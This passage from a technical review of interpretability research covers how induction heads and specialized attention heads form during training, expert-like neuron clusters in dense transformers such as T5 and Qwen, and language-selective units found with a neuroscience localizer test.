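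To test whether induction heads caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the key at each position could blend in the key of the previous position. This let a single head do both steps. One-layer models then made the same jump, and deeper models made it earlier. For large models Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, but in small models without feed-forward layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the benefit from context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences from context. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

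### How two useless halves become useful

Neither half of the mechanism is any good for this job without the other, so it is not obvious how gradient descent finds the pair. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a very small model, with two attention layers of one head each. The model sees N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must return its label. Three learned numbers describe the induction head, and all start at zero:

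- γ is how strongly the output copies what the second layer retrieves.
- β is how strongly the second layer matches the repeated item against what the first layer retrieved.
- α is how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.

An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of everything in the context. That average contains a little of the right label, so copying it to the output already helps, and the copying strength γ grows first. The untrained first layer also mixes a trace of each item into the label that follows it. Once γ has grown, matching on that trace helps too, and the matching strength β starts to grow. It grows slowly because the trace is weak and the gradient on β is only about 1/N², where N is the number of item-label pairs. Once β has grown, sharpening the first layer's attention helps a lot, and α, which controls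 that sharpness, rises quickly. The total time grows with N², so ten times as many pairs take about a hundred times as long.

The two heads in this model were never interchangeable, because only the second can use the output of the first. The result explains how heads in different layers take on different roles, but not how heads within one layer come to differ.

### Repetition in the training text

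Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) selected training passages by whether they contained a repeated pair of tokens, and kept everything else about training the same. Induction heads became stronger as the share of passages with repeats increased, and none formed when only 30% of passages had them. In experiments with artificial data, the properties that mattered most were how often pairs recur and how reliably the same second token follows the first.

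The timing depends mainly on how much text the model processes per update. With B sequences of C tokens in each update, induction heads appear after about U updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512 sequences, it gives about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

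Longer contexts thus make induction heads form after fewer updates, but delay them in the model that Muşat and colleagues analysed. This is probably because the extra pairs in that model's longer contexts are only distractors, whereas longer stretches of real text contain more repeats to learn from.

In the experiment with selected passages, Aoyama and colleagues changed only which text the model saw, and whether a type of head appeared depended on that choice. This is direct evidence that the structure of the data helps cause specialization.

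### Heads that start alike

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked every head in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. At many points in training, they made small random changes to one head's weights and estimated how much the loss rose. A larger rise suggests that the head's weights hold more information about the data.

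The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token formed next, and induction heads formed last. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. Sorting the heads by the shape of their curves alone gave the same groups as sorting them by function. Some heads also changed function during training, helping to predict common phrases before they became previous-token or induction heads.

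The two induction heads had nearly equal scores on general text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. Ablating that head hurt the model most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. So heads of the same type can specialize further. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues caution that their method's ranking of heads is more trustworthy than its exact values.

### Why splitting up lowers the loss

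The theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* is simple enough for its authors to calculate how training separates the heads. Each input is a sequence of L tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal built from F hidden features:

signal = Σ_f θ_f k*_f

The features k*_f are the same in every sequence, but their strengths θ_f vary. The task is to return the token with the signal. Each head h scores every token by its dot product with a single learned vector k_h, converts the scores into attention weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The layer averages the outputs of its H heads.

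Two sets of numbers describe the heads:

m_hf = k_h · k*_f

q_hh′ = k_h · k_h′

The alignment of each head h with each feature f and the overlap between each pair of heads together determine how much of each head responds only to noise. When D is very large, the loss depends only on these alignments and overlaps, so one can follow training by tracking them instead of every weight.

This simplified example has two heads, two features, five tokens and no noise. One feature is constant, and the other flips sign at random from sequence to sequence. In both heads, the constant feature gives the right token a score of 1 and the other four tokens a score of 0. A head that also aligns with the flipping feature adds 1 to the right token's score when the sign matches and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. The error below is the squared difference between 1 and the average attention on the right token.

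| Alignment with the flipping feature | Attention, positive sign | Attention, negative sign | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.354 |
| Both heads, same direction | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.382 |
| The heads in opposite directions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.331 |

If both heads align in the same direction, they do worse than if they ignore the feature, because their errors are large half the time and squaring gives large errors more weight. If they align in opposite directions, one of them always has the correct sign. That head gains 0.24 of attention, while the other loses only 0.20. Specialization therefore lowers the prediction error, so no separate loss term is needed to encourage it.

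The heads specialize in two stages. First, they all align with the constant feature, because doing so improves every head in the same way. They then separate along the flipping feature. The gradient along this feature is zero while the heads' alignment with it is exactly zero, so they sit at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls if they move apart. Random initial weights and noise from training on small batches leave the heads slightly off this point, and the deviation grows exponentially. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature after about one unit of training time and the flipping feature after about ten.

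With more features of different strengths, the heads learn them one after another, strongest first. A head that starts in the wrong direction can still switch later.

With ordinary softmax, the heads end up learning combinations of features rather than one feature each. For example, one head learns feature 1 plus feature 2, and another learns feature 1 minus feature 2. The heads are specialized, but ablating either one would disturb the handling of both features.

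### Heads with nothing to do

The choice of attention function affects how cleanly the heads specialize. With softmax, a head that doesn't match the signal in a given sequence must still attend somewhere, so it adds noise to the output. Giving each head a fixed weight doesn't solve this, because a head that adds noise in one sequence may be useful in the next.

An alternative to softmax called softmax-1 adds a term to the denominator, so a head's total attention can fall below 100%. If that term is 20 and all five tokens score 0, the total is 5/25, or 20%. If one of them scores 6 instead, the total rises to about 95%. This example leaves out the overall output scale that the model also learns. BERT's heads may achieve something similar with ordinary softmax when they attend to the separator token.

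The paper also derives a third function, Bayes-softmax, which normalizes over all heads and tokens at once:

a_hl = exp(s_hl + b_h) / ((1/H) Σ_h′ Σ_l′ exp(s_h′l′ + b_h′))

Here s_hl is the score that head h gives to token l, and b_h is a learned offset. A head with weak scores contributes little whenever another head has strong ones. When the signal takes a limited number of forms and each has at least one head, this function can reach the lowest possible error. Each head also tends to learn a single feature. In a test on handwritten digits, softmax heads blended several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct ones.

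Ordinary language models use softmax, so under this theory their heads should divide the work but mix features. The harm from surplus heads depends on the task, however. According to the paper, surplus heads do almost no harm in a related model where attention layers learn regression from examples.

### How much data specialization needs

Most language models are trained on new text at each step, so longer training also means more data. To separate training length from the amount of data, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models with 32 heads each on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. They kept the version from each run with the lowest error on unseen text and checked how often its best single head attended most to a word's grammatical parent, for example from an object to its verb.

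This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small datasets began to overfit early. Even with more passes over the same sequences, they never showed the sudden improvement that came with syntactic heads in runs on larger datasets.

To explain this, Catteau and colleagues returned to the model with hidden features, but fixed the number of sequences N and added a penalty of strength λ on squared weights. They asked which heads minimize the total loss as the ratio α = N/D increases. In this model specialization is a phase transition, which means that some measured quantity is non-analytic at a critical value of α, where its curve or one of its derivatives has a kink or a jump. For example, the alignment with the flipping feature is exactly zero up to the critical ratio and then starts to rise. Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite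 N and D, so a finite network can show a steep rise but not a true kink.

How the heads specialize depends on the strength of the penalty. When it is strong enough, the two heads remain identical until α reaches the critical value, and then align with the flipping feature in opposite directions. When it is weak, the heads can go through an intermediate phase in which they differ only because each has fitted chance patterns in the training data. This phase delays real specialization, and it means that different attention patterns alone do not show that two heads have different useful functions.

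If several features vary in strength, a series of transitions occurs, and weaker features need more data. Catteau and colleagues call this a statistical form of simplicity bias because it follows from which solution fits the data best, not from the order in which training finds things.

The same quantity can control both the data threshold and the training time. Let C be the curvature with which the prediction loss falls as the heads begin to align with the strongest feature. For a small alignment m, the part of the total loss that depends on m is

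½ (λ − αC) m²

Specialization lowers this as soon as αC exceeds λ, so the critical ratio is α_c = λ/C. If λ is 3 and C is 0.5, the heads need six sequences per dimension, or 30,000 sequences when D is 5,000. When each update instead uses fresh data and there is no penalty, the alignment grows as

m(τ) = m(0) e^(Cτ)

and the time it takes to become noticeable is proportional to 1/C. A feature with twice the curvature therefore needs half the data and half the time. This exact match holds only in limiting cases, with a strong penalty for the data threshold and tiny initial weights for the training time.

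An abrupt change during training may thus reflect the point at which the data can support a specialized solution, but it doesn't have to. Muşat and colleagues assumed that every update uses the entire data distribution, so their model never lacks data. Its induction head takes a long time to form only because the gradients are weak.

The BERT result fits the theory only in part. The four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size, but the theory predicts that they would emerge at different dataset sizes if each were a separate feature with its own strength. Stopping each run at its lowest error also makes the threshold depend on the learning rate, so the effects of data quantity and optimization are not fully separated. The calculation relies on an unproven assumption about the form of the solutions, although simulations agree with it.

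### From one layer to a language model

Neither version of the hidden-feature model penalizes distance or activity, or uses a task that changes over time. The second version penalizes large weights, but heads specialize in the first without that penalty. Structured data, random initial differences and gradient descent are enough for heads to specialize. If "modular" requires only specialized parts, this is a counterexample to the strong disanalogy argument's premise that networks without brain-like constraints do not become modular.

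Both versions use artificial inputs and a single attention layer with a preset number of heads. Real models stack many layers, and there is less theory about how the layers come to differ. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed deeper models trained on natural text, again without feed-forward layers. They proved that, early in training, the weights in every layer approximate the same statistics of the text, such as which tokens follow one another and which appear in similar contexts. The layers diverge later, after the period the proof covers.

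None of these theories covers feed-forward layers, which are a harder test because their neurons don't start out divided into groups, as attention is divided into heads. Any clusters would have to form during training.

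## Expert-like clusters of neurons in dense transformers

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron in a feed-forward layer takes part in processing every token. Researchers call such models dense, to distinguish them from mixture-of-experts models. For an input vector x from the residual stream, a dense layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

F(x) = Σ_i φ(w_in,i · x) w_out,i

A transformer's feed-forward layer sums the contributions of its neurons, and their order doesn't affect the result. A neuron's position in the layer is therefore arbitrary, and no two neurons are closer together than any others. If training produces groups of neurons that work together, their members could be anywhere in the layer, so researchers have to find the groups from the neurons' weights or activity.

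### Sparse activity

When φ is ReLU, a neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the layer's output. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) counted the active neurons in T5, a family of Google language models that use ReLU, after fine-tuning the models on tasks such as sentiment classification and reading comprehension. In the 700-million-parameter version, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. In an untrained model, around 50% of neurons are active, since random weights give positive and negative inputs about equally often. Larger models were sparser. In the 3-billion-parameter version, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3% of the neurons, compared with about 60% of inputs in the 60-million-parameter version.

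T5's training objective doesn't penalize neuron activity, yet most of its neurons are inactive most of the time. Sparse activity therefore doesn't require an energy constraint. But sparse activity doesn't imply that neurons form groups. A layer could activate a different scattered 5% of its neurons for every input, with no set of neurons regularly active together.

### Sorting a finished layer into experts

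To look for groups, Zhang, Lin and colleagues converted trained dense models into mixture-of-experts models. They split each layer into experts of 32 neurons, using one of two methods. The first groups neurons with similar input weights. The second multiplies the activations of each pair of neurons on every input where both are active and adds up the products. It then divides the neurons so that pairs with high totals mostly end up in the same expert.

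Regrouping the neurons doesn't change the layer's output. If the columns of W_1 are the neurons' input weights, the rows of W_2 are their output weights, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

φ(xW_1) W_2 = φ(xW_1P) Pᵀ W_2

This holds because φ acts on each neuron separately and PPᵀ is the identity matrix. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 3, 0, 2 and 0 on some input. Putting the first and third neurons in one expert and the other two in another does not change the layer's output. The second expert adds zero, so the model could skip it for this input.

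In practice, experts are rarely completely inactive, so skipping them causes some error. To limit this error, Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to predict which experts would be most active on each input, and computed only those. They also tried an ideal router, which picks experts by their true activity. The table shows the accuracy of the 700-million-parameter T5 when it used 20% of its feed-forward neurons.

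| Grouping | Router | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Trained | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| By joint activity | Trained | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| By joint activity | Ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |

*MoEfication* is best known for showing that models keep over 95% of their performance with 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Because even random groups of neurons kept nearly all of the accuracy with the ideal router, this result is mostly evidence of sparse activity and much weaker evidence of expert-like groups.

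A cruder router, which represents each expert by the input weights of one neuron picked at random from that expert, gives better evidence for groups. Accuracy on reading comprehension fell to 29.2% with random groups, but was 54.7% with groups based on joint activity. A single neuron therefore helps predict whether the rest of its group will be active, which would not be true if each input used an unrelated set of neurons.

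The router also chose some experts more often than others. In the smallest T5, it chose some for more than 80% of inputs in the sentiment task and others for fewer than 10%. These results show that certain neurons respond together, but they don't establish what those neurons respond to.

### Testing the groups for functions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether neurons in the same expert also share a function. They defined 576 "sub-functions", each a choice between two classes, and sorted them into three broad functions:

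- The semantic function has 529 sub-functions. Each one is to tell apart two senses of a word, with 100 sentences for each sense.
- The knowledge function has 39, one for each kind of factual relation. Each one is to tell true facts from false ones made by swapping in the wrong person, place or thing.
- The task function has 8, taken from a standard set of language tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases.

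A neuron's activation for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. Its score for a sub-function is its average precision, which measures how well these activations separate the two classes. Suppose a neuron ranks six sentences containing "bank" from highest to lowest activation, and the three about money come first, second and fourth. The share of money sentences up to each of those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these shares, about 0.92. A neuron can also be informative by activating less for one class, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also scored the reversed ranking and kept the higher score. An uninformative neuron scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

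The top 1% of neurons in each layer were selected for every sub-function. In trained models, sub-functions of the same broad function shared more of these neurons than sub-functions of different broad functions. In untrained models, any two sets overlapped by about 1%, as expected by chance. The separation in trained models was only partial, since the top neurons for knowledge and for tasks also overlapped more than in untrained models.

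They then used the *MoEfication* method to assign the neurons in each layer of T5's encoder to 16 experts, without changing how the model ran. If the experts were unrelated to function, the top neurons for a sub-function would be spread over them at random, and the number in any one expert would follow a hypergeometric distribution. For each expert, they counted the top neurons across all the sub-functions of a broad function. They called the expert functional if a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand cases.

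| Model and grouping | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, expert groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The table shows the share of experts that counted as functional. For knowledge and tasks, the share is far higher with the expert grouping than with random grouping. For semantics, the difference is much smaller, and a quarter of the random groups also counted as functional.

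### How concentrated the functions are

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly a function is concentrated in an expert with the modularization degree:

degree = (r / n_E) / (Mk / N)

Here r is the expert's total number of top neurons, n_E is the number of neurons in the expert, M is the number of sub-functions, k is the number of top neurons for each sub-function, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron that is a top neuron for three sub-functions counts three times in r. A degree of 1 means that the expert's share of top neurons is proportional to its size.

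As an example, assume that a layer has 3,072 neurons, so each of the 16 experts has 192, and the top 1% is about 31 neurons. The 8 tasks then have 8 × 31 = 248 top places between them. If one expert has 51 of these places, its degree is

(51 / 192) / (248 / 3,072) ≈ 0.266 / 0.081 ≈ 3.3

This is close to the average of 3.28 for T5's functional experts in the task function. The averages for knowledge and semantics were 2.69 and 2.00. If the top places were spread evenly, each expert in the example would have 15.5, so this one has more than three times its share. But almost four-fifths of the top places are in other experts, so such an expert is specialized for these tasks without being the only place where the model handles them.

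Random groups score high on semantics because the test assumes that the sub-functions are independent, although many of them share their best neurons. In the extreme case, the same 31 neurons would be best for all 529 pairs of word senses. Each expert would then be expected to have 529 × 31 / 16 ≈ 1,025 top places, and it would count as functional at about 1,120. A random group that happened to contain three of the 31 neurons would have 3 × 529 = 1,587. About 30% of random groups would contain three or more and would therefore pass without having any common purpose. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-functions aren't independent. The meaningful figure is therefore the lead over random groups, which is about 9 percentage points for semantics, 15 for knowledge and 11 for tasks.

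A further analysis avoided this problem by testing each sub-function separately. Random groups passed 0.1% of the time, as expected from the threshold of one in a thousand. The expert groups in T5 passed 3.0% of the time for semantics, 3.8% for knowledge and 3.9% for tasks. These rates are at least thirty times chance. But with 16 experts in a layer, they amount to only about half an expert per layer for each sub-function, so for many sub-functions a layer has no expert that stands out.

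T5's neurons cluster by function, at least mildly. This counts against the strong disanalogy argument more than specialized attention heads do, because nobody divided these neurons into groups before training. But so far the experts have shown only selective responses, and most of the best neurons for a given function lie outside any single expert.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran the same tests on Switch Transformer, a Google model that resembles T5 but has built-in experts in every second layer. The shares of functional experts were 35.4% for semantics, 26.0% for knowledge and 21.9% for tasks, all higher than in T5. Random regroupings of the same neurons gave shares of 22.6%, 5.2% and 0.3%. Training seems to separate functions more cleanly when the architecture supplies the divisions, as it does with attention heads.

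### Disturbing the experts

To test whether the experts have a causal effect, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues added random noise to the activations of selected experts in T5. They divided each of the last four encoder layers, where the best neurons for tasks were most accurate, into 96 smaller experts. They ranked these experts by their combined scores on four tasks, then measured T5's accuracy on those four and five others.

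Adding noise to the top 10% of experts in these layers, about 3% of all the experts in the encoder, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to the level of random guessing. The researchers also added noise to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons, regardless of group. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, noise in whole experts did more damage. They suggest that neurons in an expert cooperate, so disturbing the whole group destroys a function that the best neurons can't perform alone.

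Disturbing the experts clearly causes the damage, but the damage isn't very selective. The experts were chosen for four tasks, and disturbing them also ruined performance on the five tasks that weren't used to choose them. All nine tests were classification tasks, so the results don't show whether the model could still tell word senses apart or recognize facts. These experts may perform some step that every classification task needs.

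Some of the damage may also come from the random noise putting the model in an unnatural state. A ReLU neuron in T5 is at zero on most inputs, but the noise makes many inactive neurons active at once and can even give them negative values, which ReLU never produces. Zero ablation would have been a gentler test here, since the main objection to it, that activations are seldom zero, doesn't apply to these neurons.

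In Switch Transformer, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues controlled which experts the model could choose in the last four layers. They then fine-tuned it on 128 examples of each task and averaged the accuracy over seven tasks:

| Experts available | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 73.23% |
| Only non-functional experts | 72.78% |
| Only functional experts | 74.45% |

Barring the functional experts lowered overall accuracy by less than half a point. On most tasks, accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so a drop this small could be chance. On two of the seven tasks, accuracy rose. The gap of 1.67 points between functional and non-functional experts is harder to dismiss, because both sets were the same size. Functional experts seem somewhat better suited to the tasks, but other experts can do nearly as well after a little fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have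 let them take over the functional experts' role, as the remaining attention heads probably did when Voita and colleagues kept training their translation models.

### When the groups form

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps, saving a copy every 5,000 steps. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts in a layer by the average score of their neurons and compared the rankings in consecutive copies. The correlation between consecutive rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while rankings of single neurons took until about 75% of training to settle. They conclude that transformers first develop a coarse modular structure and then refine the function of each neuron.

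Averaging should account for part of this difference, because an expert's score is the mean over many neurons, so random changes in single neurons largely cancel out. Random groups of the same size are averaged too, yet their rankings settled more slowly than those of the real experts. This control is imperfect because the averages of random groups are probably almost equal, so even tiny changes can reorder them. The experts seem to differ in function from early in training, which is also when induction heads form, but the gap between 15% and 75% probably exaggerates how much earlier the groups settle.

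Another problem with the T5 analysis is that it grouped neurons using the last checkpoint and applied that grouping to all the earlier ones. The results still show that neurons that end up in the same expert already had related functions early in training. But the method can't detect groups that formed early and later broke up, so it may make the structure look more stable than it was. Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem, because its experts are fixed from the start. In that model, the share of functional experts fluctuated strongly around step 20,000 and took longer to level off than in T5.

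The method also depends on the functions the researchers chose. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that their three functions overlap and leave out others, such as syntax, and that a transformer may divide its work differently. One alternative is to look for modules without choosing the functions in advance.

### Using the groups in fine-tuning

If the clusters reflect a useful division of work, a model might learn a new task better when only the relevant clusters are active. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, tested this with a method they call emergent mixture of experts. In one or two late layers, they grouped neurons with similar input weights, usually into 64 experts. They then scored each expert by multiplying the input vector by the average of its neurons' input weights:

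g_e = x · mean(w_in,i for i in e)

Each expert's score was the average input to its neurons before the nonlinear function, so scoring needed no trained router and added no parameters. For each token, the model used only the 16 or 32 experts with the highest scores.

The improvements were small but consistent. Fine-tuning with the experts switched on raised the average score of BERT-Large on eight language tasks from 84.35 to 85.09. On the MMLU exam, Llama2-7B improved from 46.96% to 47.58% and a 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 56.18% to 57.11%. In these experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, not the feed-forward weights.

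Qiu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from fine-tuning with expert selection or from using it afterward. Switching on the selection only after fine-tuning didn't help on average. Fine-tuning with the selection and then returning to the ordinary dense model kept almost all of the gain. The benefit therefore comes from what the attention layers learn while many feed-forward neurons are inactive. They suggest that the selection blocks neurons that would interfere with the new task. If so, the clusters separate helpful neurons from harmful ones to some extent, but gains of less than one point are only weak evidence for that.

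They also recorded which experts each task used. One expert was active in all eight tasks. Another was used heavily in two tasks, one on paraphrase and one on inference between sentences, but hardly at all in two other tasks that test the same abilities. This expert therefore can't be specialized for either ability. It may respond to something else that differs between the datasets, such as their style or subject matter. An expert can thus be selective for particular tasks without matching any ability that a researcher would name.

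### Models with gated activations

Most of this evidence comes from models with ReLU. In most current language models, each neuron has a second set of input weights, which acts as a gate:

h = φ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making such layers faster, the most common version is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use. Its φ is close to zero for strongly negative inputs but almost never exactly zero, so there is no clear line between active and silent neurons. The original *MoEfication* method can't handle this directly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with BERT, which has a smooth activation function but no gate. They switched it to ReLU and trained it for another 400 steps, after which more than 80% of inputs activated less than 10% of the neurons. This result doesn't show whether the original BERT had the same structure before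 the switch to ReLU.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, used a definition of sparsity that doesn't require activations to be exactly zero. For each token, they kept the neurons with the largest activations until these made up a chosen share of the layer's total activity, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have activations of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 90% of the total, so a 90% rule drops the other three and the sparsity is 60%. They looked for the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy.

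| Model | Highest sparsity with at most 1% loss |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% |

Gated models can thus do without half or more of their neurons on a given token, and larger models can usually do without more. The figure for Gemma3-27B rose to 84% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These values aren't directly comparable to the 95% or more of T5's neurons that are inactive on most inputs, because T5's neurons were already exactly zero and didn't have to be removed. But the tolerance for sparsity arose without ReLU or a penalty on activity, and it varied a good deal from task to task. As with T5, sparsity alone doesn't show that the neurons form groups.

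For gated models, the most direct evidence of groups comes from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*. They recorded how open each neuron's gate was on 48 language tasks in ten categories, such as translation and summarization. To tell general neurons from specialized ones, they averaged each neuron's activity on each task, then divided the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. They counted a neuron as specialized if this ratio was above 0.6. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 on four tasks has a ratio of 0.07 and counts as general, while one with averages of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 has a ratio of about 1.4 and counts as specialized.

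In Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons were highly active on every task. Others were active mainly on certain tasks, and related tasks tended to activate the same specialized neurons. Most of these were in the middle layers, while the first and last layers had mainly general ones. This resembles what Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in T5, where some experts were needed for most inputs and others for few.

Zhao and colleagues then turned these patterns into experts without further training. They put the most active neurons of each layer, between 20% and 70% of the total, into a group that is always on. They sorted the rest into clusters by their activity across tasks and routed each token to some of them. In a separate test, they ignored the clusters and dropped the neurons with the weakest gates one by one. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks.

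| Neurons dropped for each token | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Half, chosen one by one | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| A quarter, in whole clusters | 67.0 | 60.4 |

Dropping a quarter of the neurons as clusters did far more harm than dropping half of them individually. Qwen lost 8.2 points with the first method and 2.3 with the second. Some of the extra loss may come from how the clusters were chosen, which relies on an average of their gate weights, whereas the individual choice uses every neuron's actual gate value. But the size of the difference suggests that the neurons a token needs are often scattered over several clusters, including ones that are mostly idle. If so, the clusters reflect real tendencies but don't separate neurons cleanly, and removing one also removes neurons needed for other work.

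Shrinking a model with the *ExpertWeaver* clusters worked better than several other methods that don't require retraining. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best alternative, which removes the same neurons for every input, scored 65.0. The comparison doesn't include random groups of the same size, which came close to the real experts in T5 when the router was ideal. The evidence for functional clusters is therefore weaker in gated models than in T5. Neurons in gated models respond selectively to groups of related tasks, but these results don't show that disturbing a cluster would impair its own tasks more than others.

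## Language-selective units found with a test from neuroscience

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues sorted T5's neurons into groups before testing the groups for functions. Neuroscientists usually start with a function, such as understanding language, and look for the parts of the brain that respond to it. The same approach works on a language model, because it needs only inputs and a record of the activity each one causes.

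The standard way to locate the brain's language network is a localizer test that the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced in 2010. A person reads sentences and strings of non-words, such as "momp" and "detlerence", in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. The strings resemble the sentences in length and appearance but have no meaning. The language network is the set of brain areas that respond more to the sentences than to the strings. Researchers define the network by this response rather than by anatomy, so they locate it separately in each person.

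The brain's language network lies mainly in frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that it specializes in language. It responds only weakly to non-words, and far more strongly to language than to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas lose much of their language but can still largely calculate, reason and infer what other people believe. According to Hanna and colleagues, it responds equally to grammar and word meaning, to both speech and writing, and in similar ways across languages.

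### The same test in a language model

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from the human experiments. After every layer, they recorded the size of each unit's activation at the last token of the input. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.

They then scored each unit with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for how much the values vary:

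t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's mean activation for sentences and for non-words, s_S and s_N are the standard deviations, and n_S and n_N are the numbers of inputs, 240 each. A unit with means of 1.2 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions has a t-value of 0.2 / 0.046, or about 4.4. The units with the highest t-values, usually the top 1%, count as the model's language network. In Llama-3-8B, the top 1% is 1,310 units.

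Ranking units by language selectivity always produces a top 1%, even in a model with no language-selective units, so the top 1% is not evidence of selectivity until someone tests those units on new inputs or by ablation.

The two sets of inputs also match less closely for a model than for a person. Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so the researchers cut every input to at most 12 tokens. A sentence of 12 common words stays mostly intact, but a string of non-words can lose most of its length and end in the middle of a word. Some of the selected units may therefore respond to whole, familiar words rather than to language in any deeper sense.

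AlKhamissi and colleagues located language-selective units in all 18 models they studied, but no ablation experiment covered all 18. They ablated the language units in ten of the models and tested the same ten for responses to new kinds of input and for similarity to brain recordings. For reasoning and social tasks, they used a second set of ten, all trained to follow instructions. Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were in both sets. None of the 18 models had more than 13 billion parameters.

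### What the units respond to

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the units on new inputs, using four conditions from brain research. Besides new sentences and scrambled non-words, they included scrambled real words, which have familiar vocabulary but no grammar, and "jabberwocky" sentences, which have grammar but invented vocabulary, as in "the bonter melivered the perlen". The brain's language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. Averaged over ten models, the selected units' responses followed a similar pattern, while those of random units did not.

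The contrast between sentences and non-words was expected, because the researchers had chosen units that showed it. The other conditions are more informative. Units that only detected familiar words would respond as strongly to scrambled words as to sentences. The units also responded more to natural language than to equations, C++ code or random characters, even though all these inputs had the same number of tokens.

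AlKhamissi and colleagues then used the units to predict recordings from the human language network. They fitted a linear model to predict the brain's response to a sentence from the units' activations for the same sentence, and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. One dataset came from 5 people who read 1,000 short sentences, and the other came from 15 people who read passages on 24 topics.

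Language units predicted the recordings better than random units only when the sets were small. In a permutation test, the advantage was significant for sets of up to 0.25% of all units in the first dataset and 0.06% in the second, or 327 and 81 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With 1% of the units, neither dataset showed a significant difference. This is probably because information about a sentence is spread over much of the residual stream, so a thousand random units already carry most of the information needed to predict the recordings.

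### Removing the units

For the ablation experiments, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units, starting with the most selective. For comparison, they removed equally many random units from the rest of the model, with three random draws each. They measured performance on three sets of language tests:

- SyntaxGym has 30 tests of grammatical knowledge.
- BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model should give the acceptable sentence in each pair the higher probability.
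- GLUE has 8 broader tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

Removing 0.125% of the units caused a large drop, with a Cohen's d of 0.8 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Removing random units gave a d of 0.1. The table shows the average score over the three benchmarks for four of the models, and a mean for all ten calculated from the published scores.

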